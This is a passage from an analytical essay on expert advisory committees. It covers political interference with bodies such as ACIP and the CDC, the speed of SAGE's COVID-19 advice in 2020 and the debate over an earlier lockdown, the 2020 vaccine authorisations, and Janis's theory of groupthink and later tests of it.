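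Johnson said that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. The rule is reasonable for a civil servant, who can raise objections with ministers in private. It fits an outside scientist less well, especially one discussing how much harm drugs do, the question the council exists to answer. Five other members resigned within a fortnight.

The government's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*, published in March 2010, allow advisers to publish their research and explain their advice in public, even when it conflicts with government policy, as long as they respect confidentiality and make clear in what capacity they are speaking. A minister who is inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first. The principles also require government and advisers not to undermine mutual trust, but this is vague enough that a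 minister could use it against another adviser who, like David Nutt, publicly criticises policy.

The principles protected advisers' freedom to speak but did not change who could dismiss them. Soon afterwards, in 2011, Parliament slightly weakened the safeguards on appointments by removing the legal requirement that the drugs council include people from particular fields, such as medicine, pharmacy and chemistry.

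### Pressure on the CDC in 2020

Political pressure on the CDC in 2020 fell mainly on its own employees. Michael Caputo, the health department's head of public affairs, and his scientific adviser, Paul Alexander, objected to articles in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, the journal in which the CDC reports its findings to doctors. Alexander thought some articles were attacks on the administration and demanded changes.

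A House of Representatives subcommittee reported in 2022 that political appointees had tried to alter, delay or rebut 19 CDC publications, sometimes successfully. The journal's editor, Charlotte Kent, told the subcommittee that a colleague had instructed her to delete one of Alexander's emails, and that she understood the instruction came from the CDC's director, Robert Redfield. Redfield said he had only told staff to ignore the email. The subcommittee's Democratic majority had an interest in embarrassing President Trump, but the report rests largely on emails and interviews with officials who had been there.

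The CDC also changed its testing guidance on 24 August 2020, telling people without symptoms that they did not necessarily need a test after close contact with an infected person. Infected people without symptoms can spread the virus, and many public health experts objected. The *New York Times* reported that the health department had posted the guidance over the objections of CDC scientists. Brett Giroir, the official in charge of testing, said that Redfield and the doctors on the White House Task Force had agreed to it. The CDC reversed the change on 18 September.

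The FDA could get around similar pressure because it had a vaccine advisory committee, VRBPAC. That autumn the White House held up the agency's guidance on how much safety data a COVID-19 vaccine would need. On 6 October the FDA included its criteria, among them a median of two months' follow-up, in the public briefing papers for VRBPAC's next meeting. The White House cleared the guidance the same day. The law required a public meeting with public papers, and officials used that requirement to publish the delayed criteria before the committee's members had done anything.

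### Two jobs in Northern Ireland

An adviser's other duties may also leave him without independence. Michael McBride, Northern Ireland's Chief Medical Officer since 2006, sat on the board of its health department and had policy responsibility for public health. He oversaw the Public Health Agency on the department's behalf, and during the pandemic he also took on operational work. He had previously been Chief Medical Officer and the department's most senior civil servant at the same time.

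McBride told the inquiry that he was "not independent in terms of policy responsibility" but was independent as a professional adviser. He recognised that he might seem to be acting in both roles at once. Hallett doubted that anyone could keep the roles apart in so small an administration. The Northern Ireland Executive, a power-sharing cabinet of ministers from rival parties, needed medical advice that did not also represent one department's position. Instead, the health department led the response and at times regarded the Executive as an obstacle. Hallett thought that a separate source of advice might have helped other departments understand sooner what was coming.

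Her first recommendation is to make the Chief Medical Officer an independent adviser with no managerial responsibilities in the department. The adviser could remain in government. Frank Atherton, the Chief Medical Officer for Wales, was on the Welsh Government's staff but told the inquiry that government policy did not constrain his advice. He regularly briefed the Welsh cabinet in person, and the government began publishing his written advice in May 2020. The drawback for Northern Ireland is that somebody else would have to do McBride's managerial work, and senior public health staff are in short supply there.

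### Kennedy replaces ACIP

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. The committee had seemed better protected than any of the advisers discussed above, because its members had fixed terms, its meetings were open and it had a role in federal law.

Kennedy explained the dismissals in a *Wall Street Journal* article and a department press release. He argued that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee, that it had become a rubber stamp and never recommended against a vaccine, and that only a "clean sweep" would restore public confidence. He also complained that the Biden administration had filled 13 of the seats in 2024, which would have kept the new administration from appointing a majority until 2028 without dismissals.

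The charge about conflicts had some historical basis. A congressional investigation in 2000 found that several members who had voted on a rotavirus vaccine had financial ties to companies developing rival versions. In 2009 the health department's inspector general found omissions in 97 per cent of the 2007 disclosure forms from outside experts on CDC committees, though many of the omissions were gaps in paperwork. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024.

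The charge that ACIP was a rubber stamp was wrong as stated. The committee withdrew its recommendation for a rotavirus vaccine in 1999 after reports of bowel obstruction, and in 2016 it advised against using the nasal spray flu vaccine that season. The 17 dismissed members wrote in *JAMA* that their removal, along with cuts to the CDC's vaccine staff, had stripped the US vaccine programme of institutional knowledge.

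Kennedy's strongest reason was his complaint about the timing of appointments. Overlapping terms should let each administration appoint some but not all members, and making many appointments in one year defeats that purpose.

Kennedy named eight replacements two days later, one of whom withdrew before the first meeting. He added others in September 2025 and in January and February 2026. Murphy (2026), the district judge who later reviewed the appointments, found in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that Kennedy had skipped the rigorous screening that ACIP's candidates had gone through for decades. Kennedy also removed medical societies from the working groups that review evidence and draft recommendations, calling them special interest groups.

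The new committee soon changed the country's vaccine advice:

- In June 2025 it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that few American doses still used.
- In September it stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccination as routine and left the choice to patients and their doctors.
- In December it voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative, including the dose given at birth.

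The CDC changed its schedules to match all three votes, but officials also changed vaccine recommendations without consulting ACIP. The largest change came on 5 January 2026, when Jim O'Neill, the CDC's acting director, cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 on the recommendation of the heads of three other health agencies. In May 2025, before the dismissals, Kennedy had ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women.

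O'Neill was in charge because the White House had dismissed the previous director, Susan Monarez, in August 2025, less than a month after she took office. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she approve ACIP's recommendations in advance, which he denied. If her account was right, Kennedy controlled both the advisers and the official who was supposed to judge their advice.

### The lawsuit

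The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025, first over the COVID-19 order and later also over the new committee. They relied on FACA's fair balance rule, which covers a committee's functions as well as its members' points of view. FACA also requires agencies to guard against inappropriate influence by whoever appoints the members.

On 16 March 2026 Murphy ruled that the groups were likely to win their challenges to the committee's membership and the January schedule. Even on the most generous reading, he wrote, only six of the fifteen members appeared to have meaningful experience in vaccines. He did not dispute that others were experts in their own fields, which included psychiatry and emergency medicine, but ACIP's charter calls for expertise in vaccines or immunisation. He blocked 13 members from serving and suspended the three votes and the January schedule.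 He did not reinstate the 17 members whom Kennedy had dismissed.

The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. In *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants*, its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), accepted that courts can enforce fair balance, but argued that judges should do so by reviewing decisions that rest on an unbalanced committee's advice, not by inspecting individual appointees' résumés. On this view, suspending the votes already protects the medical groups, and blocking the appointees adds only judicial control over an executive body.

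On appeal, the government argued that courts should leave the appointments alone because they could review the resulting policy. This is a better argument than its earlier position on the schedules. When Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles, the government's lawyer said no. If courts could review neither the appointments nor the policy, FACA's rule on balance would mean very little.

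The appeal judges heard the case in Boston on 6 October. Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that some of them were uneasy about Murphy's remedy. The chief judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees, and that it was hard to tell what harm the block was meant to prevent. A ruling for the government on the remedy would let Kennedy rebuild the committee without settling whether the first set of replacements was lawful.

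By then ACIP had not met since Murphy's order. It had cancelled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel the next, due on 21 to 23 October. The government said the order left too few members for a quorum and that any new appointees would face another challenge. Woodward and Zorn quoted the medical groups' lawyer as saying in an interview that if Kennedy made more appointments, "you can rest assured that we will act". The groups answered that Kennedy could solve the problem by appointing qualified people.

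Georgetown Law's case tracker for *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al* lists filings up to 22 September 2026 and no decision on the appeal. Unless the judges have ruled since the October hearing, the block on the 13 members remains in force in December. The rest of Murphy's order does not depend on that ruling.

### Why legal force invites political control

The Preventive Services Task Force, another American panel, shows why a committee with more legal power may end up with less independence. Its 16 volunteer members grade services such as cancer screening and drugs that prevent HIV infection. A Texas company, Braidwood Management, and other plaintiffs objected to covering some of these services and argued that the government had appointed the members unconstitutionally. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*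 in June 2025. The reasoning goes in steps:

1. When the Task Force's grades were only advice, insurers could ignore them, and few people had reason to care who appointed its members.
2. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most private health plans to cover, free of charge, any service that the Task Force graded A or B. Its members could now impose costs on insurers and employers.
3. Under the Constitution, people who hold continuing posts with significant federal authority are officers of the United States. The president must nominate the principal ones and the Senate must confirm them. A department head may appoint "inferior" officers if Congress allows it, but a superior must direct and supervise their work.
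4. The Senate had never confirmed the Task Force's members. Their appointments were therefore valid only if they were inferior officers under the health secretary's supervision.
5. The Court found that they were, because the secretary could dismiss them at will and could review and block their recommendations before they took effect.

Congress had also required that the members and their recommendations be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. The Court held that this was compatible with dismissal at will. Under its reading, members should use their own judgement, but the secretary can replace them and prevent their recommendations from becoming binding. Supporters of free screening therefore won with an argument that gave the secretary firm control over the screening experts.

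Part of this depends on the American Constitution, but the political reasoning applies more widely. A minister who is free to ignore advice loses little by leaving a critic in place. If the advice is binding, the minister can avoid an unwelcome result only by changing the law or replacing the members, and replacing the members is usually quicker. Binding advice from experts who are protected from dismissal also raises a democratic objection, because voters who dislike the result cannot vote out the people responsible.

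One option is to keep the advisers in place and have a politician or senior official publicly adopt or reject each recommendation. The CDC director could already reject ACIP's recommendations, so Kennedy's department could have turned down the old committee's advice without dismissing anyone. But the department would have had to explain why, and a new committee was more likely to make recommendations the department wanted to accept.

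After the ruling, the health department cancelled the Task Force's July 2025 meeting, and a government shutdown prevented the one in November. Kennedy later removed the chair and vice chair, then named eight new members in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026). The medical groups had relied mainly on FACA to challenge the new ACIP, but they could not use it here because Congress had exempted the Task Force from that law.

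A health secretary can stop a committee from giving advice without dismissing any of its members. The National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which is separate from ACIP, advises the health department on vaccine policy. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reported that the committee last met in 2024 and that Kennedy was looking for new members for it in August 2026. That month, with ACIP also unable to meet, President Trump signed an executive order calling for children to receive their vaccines at separate visits.

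### Renewing a committee without frightening it

Governments need some way to renew expert bodies. A committee may become complacent or too close to an industry, and if its members choose their own successors, nobody outside can correct it. An election can also legitimately change what a government wants from its advisers, including how they weigh individual choice against protecting the whole population. A committee that much of the public has stopped believing will not persuade many people to be vaccinated, however sound its advice.

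The opposite worry is that advisers who can be dismissed at any time will soften what they say. This is hard to prove, because a scientist who tones down a paragraph before anyone else reads it leaves no evidence. Some advisers resigned after Nutt's dismissal rather than stay on such terms, and departures like these may make the remaining group more compliant even if nobody changes their mind. Still, removable advisers do not always give way. Three of Kennedy's own appointees voted against the change on hepatitis B.

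Kennedy's stated aim was to restore trust, but early surveys suggest that trust has kept falling. KFF, a health research organisation, found that 63 per cent of Americans trusted the CDC for information about vaccines in September 2023, 57 per cent in July 2025 and 50 per cent that autumn. The decline began before he took office, and the surveys cannot separate the effect of the dismissals from that of his other actions. But replacing a whole committee in two days gave people who trusted the old members a reason to doubt the new ones. The American Academy of Pediatrics began publishing its own vaccine schedule, so parents could find two conflicting sets of national advice.

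Regular turnover is a better method. If ACIP's four-year terms ended in equal yearly batches, a new administration could replace about half the members within two years while the others passed on their experience. Removing a member before their term ended could require a published reason, such as an undeclared conflict of interest or persistent absence. An administration that wanted faster change would have to overrule the committee openly.

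A dispute over membership could also leave the government without a working committee in an emergency. Woodward and Zorn complained that if a new pathogen appeared, the government would have to go back to the district court to have the order changed. Whoever was to blame, a new vaccine could arrive before there was a working ACIP to recommend who should receive it first.

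## Speed: from first warning to usable advice

Even a well-chosen, independent committee is of little use if its advice arrives after the decision. Between a first warning and a decision, somebody has to notice the threat, convene the experts and turn ministers' worries into questions. The experts then get data, analyse them and agree on an answer. Finally, somebody briefs the decision-makers, who decide. These eight stages overlap, and a group often has to return to an earlier one when the question changes or new data arrive.

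In early 2020, British officials noticed the new virus within days, and SAGE first met on 22 January, but the government did not announce a lockdown until 23 March. Unclear objectives and poor data account for most of that two-month gap, and the scientists' meetings took up very little of it.

### January 2020: noticing and convening

The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. On 2 January ProMED, a service that alerts health workers to emerging diseases, published an update about it. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reports that Jonathan Van-Tam forwarded the bulletin the next day to Peter Horby, the chair of NERVTAG, and asked him to report anything he heard from academic contacts in China. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence about a week later, which let laboratories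 elsewhere design a test. In *Chapter 1* of their technical report, the UK's chief medical officers and their colleagues called the speed at which information crossed borders impressive, and they expect similar speed in future pandemics that begin in countries with strong science.

COBR first met about the virus on 24 January, two days after SAGE did. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired the meeting. The UK confirmed its first cases at the end of the month.

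Analysis could also be quick, even with very little data. By 17 January Chinese officials had confirmed only about 40 cases in Wuhan, but three infected travellers had turned up in Thailand and Japan. Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London used those three to estimate the size of the outbreak. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served some 19 million people. If about ten days passed between infection and detection, the chance that an infected person would fly abroad in that time was 10 × 3,300 ÷ 19 million, or about 1 in 575. Three exported cases therefore implied 3 × 575, or about 1,700, cases in Wuhan. The uncertainty range was about 400 to 4,500, and even the lowest figure was ten times the official count.

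### February: the slow stages

By the end of February, the government's reasonable worst-case scenario was that 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus and about 1 per cent of those infected would die, which would mean more than half a million deaths in a country of 67 million. Yet the cabinet did not meet during the half-term school break, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a COBR meeting until 2 March. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* quotes Hallett's description of February as "a lost month".

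The month mattered most for data, because a country needs weeks to train laboratory staff, buy equipment and connect hospitals' records, while a modeller can rerun a model overnight. On 17 March British laboratories could still process only 6,084 tests a day, against a goal of 25,000. Until shortly before then, hospitals had not tested all their pneumonia patients for the virus, so doctors could easily miss an infected person who had not been abroad. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, decision-makers did not appreciate how far the virus was spreading undetected because testing was limited and surveillance inadequate. Misleading assurances from the health department about the country's preparedness made this worse.

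SAGE was not pressing for drastic action either. The *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020) show that on 5 March it saw no scientific grounds to move away from containment, which meant finding each infected person and isolating their contacts. At the same meeting, SAGE heard that intensive care units had found infected patients with no link to foreign travel or a known case, and correctly took this as a sign of sustained spread within the UK.

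A few such patients imply a large epidemic. Suppose that one infected person in a hundred needs intensive care and gets there 15 days after infection. Each patient then represents about a hundred people infected 15 days ago. If infections have doubled every five days since, about 800 people are now being infected for every hundred infected then. If they have doubled every three days, the number is 3,200. Scientists needed to know the doubling time to judge how urgent the situation was, but they had little British data from which to estimate it.

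### What a day of delay costs

When cases double every *T* days, a delay of *d* days contains *d/T* doublings. The number of cases therefore grows by a factor of

2^(*d/T*).

The factors for a delay of two days and a delay of a week are:

| Delay | Cases double every 5 days | Cases double every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 7 days | 2.6 | 5.0 |

A two-day wait for better advice thus leaves a government with 30 to 60 per cent more cases, which may be acceptable if the advice is much better. A week's wait leads to a far larger increase, and its size depends heavily on the doubling time. The formula holds only while growth is steady, so it overstates the increase once people start to avoid one another or many have become immune.

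On 16 March SAGE thought that UK cases might be doubling every five to six days. By 23 March it estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days, and later studies also estimated that the doubling time before lockdown was closer to three days than five. Over two weeks, cases grow sevenfold if they double every five days and 25-fold if they double every three. Hospital planners using the five-day figure would therefore have expected less than a third of the patients who were coming.

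Vallance later told a parliamentary committee that SAGE's advice changed in the middle of March because the doubling time had turned out to be three days. The climate scientists Julia Hargreaves and James Annan dispute this on their blog, julesandjames (2023), because SAGE still put the doubling time at five to six days in its minutes of 16 March and adopted the faster figure only on 23 March. The minutes support them on the doubling time, but Vallance also recalled that the modellers had realised the epidemic was further ahead than they had thought, and SAGE did reach that conclusion on 13 March. He may have conflated the two corrections. Individual modellers may also have suspected the faster growth before SAGE agreed on it.

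The government's daily figures were consistent with a three-day doubling time. Confirmed UK cases rose fivefold in a week, from 373 on 10 March to 1,950 on 17 March. However, laboratories were also doing many more tests each day, so the count would have risen even if the epidemic had not grown. A survey that tested a fixed number of randomly chosen people each week would have separated the two effects, but the UK had no such survey until late April.

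### How old data misled SAGE

SAGE learned on 13 March that the data reaching its modellers were five to seven days old. If cases double every three days, the current number is three to five times higher than the one the modellers see. Correcting for the lag requires assuming a doubling time. A modeller who assumed six days instead of three would multiply a five-day-old figure by 1.8 instead of 3.2, and the shortfall would be larger with older data.

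On 10 March SAGE estimated that the UK was four to five weeks behind Italy, which had just announced a national lockdown. On that timetable the UK would have reached the same point on 7 April at the earliest. By 18 March SAGE had cut its estimate to two to four weeks. If both epidemics were growing at the same rate, the gap should not have changed in those eight days. The UK had been closer to Italy than SAGE first thought, so its government had much less time to prepare.

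Besides delay, access to data was a problem. On 10 March SAGE asked Public Health England and the modellers to discuss how to make surveillance data more useful, for example by including the location of cases. According to the *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), on the day of the lockdown a research network was still collecting details of about 500 hospital patients. Later that month SAGE called for a single set of figures for use across government, because forecasts of health service demand did not fully match SPI-M-O's modelling.

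Some of the delay was unavoidable. An infected person usually takes about five days to develop symptoms and another week or so to become ill enough for hospital, so even a perfect record of admissions reflects infections from nearly two weeks earlier. Advisers who wait for hospital data before resolving a disagreement will always be late in a fast epidemic. Advisers therefore have to tell ministers what they suspect, how confident they are and how much harm waiting for firmer evidence would do.

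### From advice to decision in March

Ministers mostly acted within the time SAGE had suggested. On 5 March it had said the evidence supported introducing isolation for people with symptoms, and then for their whole households, within one to two weeks, and extra protection for people over 65 or with certain illnesses roughly two weeks after that. The government asked people with symptoms to stay at home from 12 March and extended this to their households on 16 March. The same day, it advised people over 70 to avoid social contact, sooner than SAGE had proposed. SAGE advised closing schools on 18 March, and the government announced the closures within hours.

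The week before lockdown is a harder case. On 16 March SAGE advised further social distancing as soon as possible, and Johnson asked everyone to avoid pubs, theatres and unnecessary travel, but compliance was voluntary. Pubs and restaurants had to close on the night of 20 March, and the order to stay at home came on 23 March. Modellers also had few results on a full lockdown until mid-March, because they had seen little sign that ministers would consider one.

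A week was too short for hospital admissions to show whether voluntary measures were having any effect. Transport and mobile phone data showed sooner how many people were staying at home, but not whether that was enough to stop the epidemic growing. Waiting was attractive because a lockdown does so much harm, but ministers were likely to end the week almost as uncertain as they began it, with many more infections.

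| Stage | What happened in the UK | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December, and Van-Tam wrote to Horby on 3 January | 3 days |
| Convening | NERVTAG met on 13 January and SAGE on 22 January | 10 to 19 days |
| Framing the question | Scientists lacked a clear statement of the government's objectives | Most of the period up to mid-March |
| Getting data | Testing and hospital surveillance grew slowly | Several weeks, plus a lag of 5 to 7 days |
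| Analysing | Modellers could produce useful estimates from small amounts of data | Days |
| Agreeing | SAGE met and its chairs approved the minutes | Up to 2 days |
| Briefing | Vallance and Whitty briefed ministers in person before the minutes arrived | Hours |
| Deciding | Schools closed quickly, while a week separated voluntary measures from lockdown | Hours to 11 days |

Several stages ran at once, so their times cannot be added to give a total. A longer delay was also not always more harmful. Losing three weeks in January, when the UK had few or no infections, did much less harm than losing one week in mid-March. But January and February were the only time when officials could have built the testing and data systems that would have made March's decisions faster.

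### Would a week have saved 23,000 lives?

Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. Her inquiry stated in the report's executive summary that modelling had "established" that this would have cut deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

The figure comes from evidence by Ferguson and a 2021 paper in *Science Translational Medicine* by Edward Knock and colleagues, most of them also at Imperial. Knock's team modelled how the virus spread through the community and care homes in each region of England, and adjusted the model until it reproduced the recorded hospital admissions, deaths and test results, including antibody tests. They used it to estimate how transmission had changed as restrictions came in, then reran it with those changes a week earlier. Deaths fell from about 48,600 to 25,600 (95 per cent credible interval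 15,900 to 38,400). Even if the model's assumptions were right, acting a week earlier could have saved as few as 10,000 lives or as many as 33,000.

Ed Humpherson (2026), writing for the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the word "established" overstated how certain the result was and that the summary misdescribed the scenario. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 estimate therefore assumes that voluntary distancing began on 9 March and lockdown on 16 March. Bringing forward only the lockdown would presumably have saved fewer lives, but the inquiry has published no figure for that. Humpherson did not question Hallett's conclusion about timing.

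In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive and promised stronger checks on statistics in later summaries. He pointed out that the main report uses more careful wording, and that Knock and colleagues had not made the treatment of voluntary measures clear. He stood by the finding on timing, which rested on all the evidence, not one model. This is a fair defence of the finding, but not of the summary, which most people will have read instead of the 800-page report.

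*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports a broader objection from Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdowns, that the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact. They are right that nobody can observe an England that locked down a week earlier. But any judgement about timing, including that an earlier lockdown would have made no difference, depends on assumptions about what would otherwise have happened. It is more useful to ask how much the answer changes under other reasonable assumptions.

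As a rough check, the growth formula implies that with a three-day doubling time, moving every measure forward by a week would have cut infections by about 80 per cent, far more than 48 per cent. A fall of 48 per cent corresponds to a doubling time of more than seven days. The gap is probably partly due to people cutting back their contacts before 16 March, which slowed growth in the week that the model removed. If restrictions reduced transmission at all, imposing them earlier would almost certainly have reduced infections, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

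Another objection is that the inquiry compared one lockdown date with another and neglected ways to avoid locking down. In allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, a scientist who gave evidence recalled hearing surprisingly little about such alternatives. Most witnesses who discussed timing favoured a lockdown one week earlier, while Hancock favoured three weeks. Hallett did find that if the advisory restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. She also found that once the government had missed that chance, it should have locked down a week sooner, and the 23,000 figure applies only to this second finding.

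### Commissions and reporting lines

SAGE's sub-groups also lost time in the spring of 2020 because the requests they received were vague, over-detailed and overlapping. If officials ask about "restrictions" without giving the options, modellers may spend days on measures that ministers have already ruled out.

The delays accumulate. Suppose a modelling group can answer five requests a week and receives eight. After a month it has 12 unanswered requests, and a new one will wait more than two weeks unless somebody moves it up the queue.

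Hallett found that SAGE worked at extreme pace, but that the UK government's failure to state its objectives clearly limited how effective the advice could be. Scientists can estimate which measures would keep intensive care within its capacity, or which would make infections fall, but the answers differ. Until ministers choose between these aims, the scientists have to guess which one to address or answer both. A better form for requests would not have solved this problem.

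Changes in the reporting line added to the delay. Vallance had been unclear how the ministerial groups were linked to SAGE. In May, two cabinet committees replaced those groups, one for strategy and one for operations, supported by the Covid-19 Taskforce. Vallance told the inquiry that this was "a more sensible system", and that officials learned to ask better questions over time.

Hallett recommended that SAGE have a clear and consistent reporting line from the start. Vallance wanted the structure receiving the advice to have staff who could coordinate practical work across departments and understood enough science and data analysis to see what the evidence implied. This is demanding because it means training or recruiting such people between emergencies and giving them other useful work in the meantime. Without them, SAGE's scientists have to spend much of an emergency explaining the same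 results to one official after another.

The sorting process that began that summer let officials combine duplicates, send back unclear questions and decide which requests were urgent. But sorting adds a step, and it may delay an unusual question if staff do not see its importance. It is also hard to tell how much sorting contributed to the later improvement, because by then the first wave had passed, the data were better, and both sides had had months of practice.

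Scotland and Wales had similar problems between public health agencies and ministers. Public Health Scotland wrote guidance after ministers had settled a policy, and ministers then had to approve it. Hallett found that some of the guidance may have been out of date before it took effect. Public Health Wales has no complete record of the advice it gave in early 2020. The Welsh Government didn't start requesting the agency's advice more systematically until 12 October, after which the agency wrote formal advice notes. Written requests and replies take a little longer than telephone calls, but officials can check them before asking the same question again.

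By autumn 2020 scientists had much better data, including a large survey that regularly tested a random sample of households. The slowest stage was now the decision by ministers, and faster science would have made little difference in England or Wales. SAGE put forward a short "circuit breaker" lockdown for England on 21 September, but the government did not begin a second national lockdown until 5 November. Welsh ministers received advice on 5 October that further restrictions were needed, and began a two-week lockdown on 23 October.

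### The vaccine committees in December 2020

The American vaccine committees faced a much narrower question than SAGE, and they knew months in advance that it was coming. Pfizer and BioNTech applied to the FDA for emergency authorisation of their vaccine on 20 November 2020. On the same day the British government formally asked its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), to assess the vaccine.

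| Date in 2020 | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | The companies apply, and the FDA calls a VRBPAC meeting for 10 December | The government asks the MHRA to assess the vaccine |
| 2 December | FDA staff are still reviewing the data | The MHRA authorises the vaccine |
| 8 December | The FDA publishes the papers for VRBPAC | Vaccination begins |
| 10 December | VRBPAC votes 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention | |
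| 11 December | The FDA authorises the vaccine | |
| 12 December | ACIP recommends it for people aged 16 and over | |
| 14 December | Vaccination begins | |

The UK's MHRA was the first regulator to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. It took 12 days from the government's request, while the United States took 21 days from the companies' application. The inquiry describes the UK as the first country to approve a COVID-19 vaccine, though Russia had approved one in August before completing a large trial.

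The public meetings account for only part of the nine-day difference. The MHRA had been reviewing data in batches as the companies produced them, and took advice from an expert committee that met in private. FDA staff reanalysed the trial's detailed records instead of relying on the companies' summaries, and this reanalysis would have taken time even without a committee. Federal rules normally require at least 15 days' public notice of an advisory meeting, but the FDA gave that notice on the day of the application, so the notice period ran alongside the staff's review. The FDA needed only one more day after the vote.

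ACIP added very little delay, because it had been preparing for months and had already voted, on 1 December, on who should be vaccinated first. The first doses left Pfizer's factory by lorry the day after ACIP recommended the vaccine. SAGE could not have prepared its lockdown advice in the same way unless ministers had told it months earlier that they might want it.

Delaying a vaccine also does a different kind of harm from delaying a lockdown. Americans began vaccination six days after the British, when COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 people a day in the United States. But factories kept making doses while the FDA deliberated, and there were far too few doses in December to slow the epidemic. The main harm was therefore that the first few million people, many of them health workers and care home residents, were protected several days later than they could have been. Some of them must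 have caught the virus in that time, but their number would have grown roughly in proportion to the delay rather than doubling every few days.

In return, anyone could read the FDA's analysis before it decided, and could watch outside experts question the agency and the companies for a day. Some VRBPAC members who voted no worried that there was little data on 16- and 17-year-olds, which a bare announcement of approval might have left out. The committee also discussed severe allergic reactions in two British health workers who had received the vaccine on 8 December. When the FDA authorised the vaccine the day after the meeting, it warned against giving it to anyone with a history of severe allergy to its ingredients. Americans learned of those reactions because the UK had started vaccinating first, so this benefit came from waiting rather than from meeting in public.

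The meetings may also have reassured people who suspected that President Trump had pushed the FDA to hurry. It is hard to tell how many more people got vaccinated as a result. In the UK, the MHRA's advisers met in private and very large numbers of older people still accepted the vaccine, but British regulators had faced much less suspicion of political interference. In the United States, where that suspicion was widespread, a public meeting was probably worth a delay of at most nine days.

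## Consensus, dissent and groupthink

When VRBPAC voted 17 to 4 in favour of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, anyone watching could see that four members disagreed. Readers of SAGE's consensus minutes usually cannot tell whether anyone at the meeting thought the agreed account was wrong.

Critics of Britain's response in early 2020 often blame "groupthink". Dominic Cummings, formerly the prime minister's chief adviser, used the word 15 times when he gave evidence to MPs (Aldag 2022, *Groupthink*). The term originally meant something more specific than experts agreeing on a mistake. The difference matters because experts can agree on a mistake for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

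### Janis's theory

The American psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term "groupthink" in 1971 after studying disastrous decisions, including the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor. *Groupthink*, an early draft of his first article on the subject, applies the term to cohesive groups in which "concurrence-seeking", the drive to agree, crowds out a realistic look at the alternatives.

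Janis argued that members of a close-knit group under stress find disagreement painful and come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes, mostly without noticing. He distinguished this from staying silent for fear of punishment, which he expected to be less common in close groups.

Groupthink occurs only in groups that are at least moderately cohesive. It is more likely when the group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes for one answer, lacks a methodical procedure, or consists of people with similar backgrounds and beliefs. The risk also rises when members face a serious threat and see little hope of a better solution than the leader's.

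Janis listed eight symptoms:

- an illusion of invulnerability
- shared excuses for ignoring warnings
- an unquestioned belief in the group's own morality
- stereotyped views of opponents
- pressure on anyone who expresses doubt
- self-censorship
- an illusion that everyone agrees
- "mindguards", members who shield the group from unwelcome information

The Bay of Pigs invasion provided examples of most of the symptoms of groupthink. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, objected to the invasion in a memorandum but raised only a few timid questions in the meetings. The president's brother Robert took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him not to push the matter further. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group.

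A group affected by groupthink considers few options, does not revisit its first choice and makes no plans for failure. In a 1989 passage that Aldag quotes, Janis required practically all the symptoms for a diagnosis of groupthink, as well as the conditions that lead to them and the defects in decision-making that follow.

### What later tests found

Janis worked from historical cases, most of which he chose because they had gone badly. A researcher who already knows that a decision failed can easily find signs of a bad process in the records. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews the more systematic work that followed. In the most ambitious of the historical studies, Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored ten decisions and agreed with Janis about which of his original seven involved groupthink. But they found that cohesion and stressful circumstances did little to predict groupthink,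 while faults in the group's organisation and procedures predicted it much better.

Laboratory experiments gave the theory less support. Across 11 of them, Esser found little support for the link between cohesion and groupthink, and in three studies members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than other people did. A separate analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. An experiment by Won-Woo Park in 2000, described by Aldag, tested the largest set of predictions, 23 relationships that the theory implies. Two came out as predicted, and seven were statistically significant in the opposite direction.

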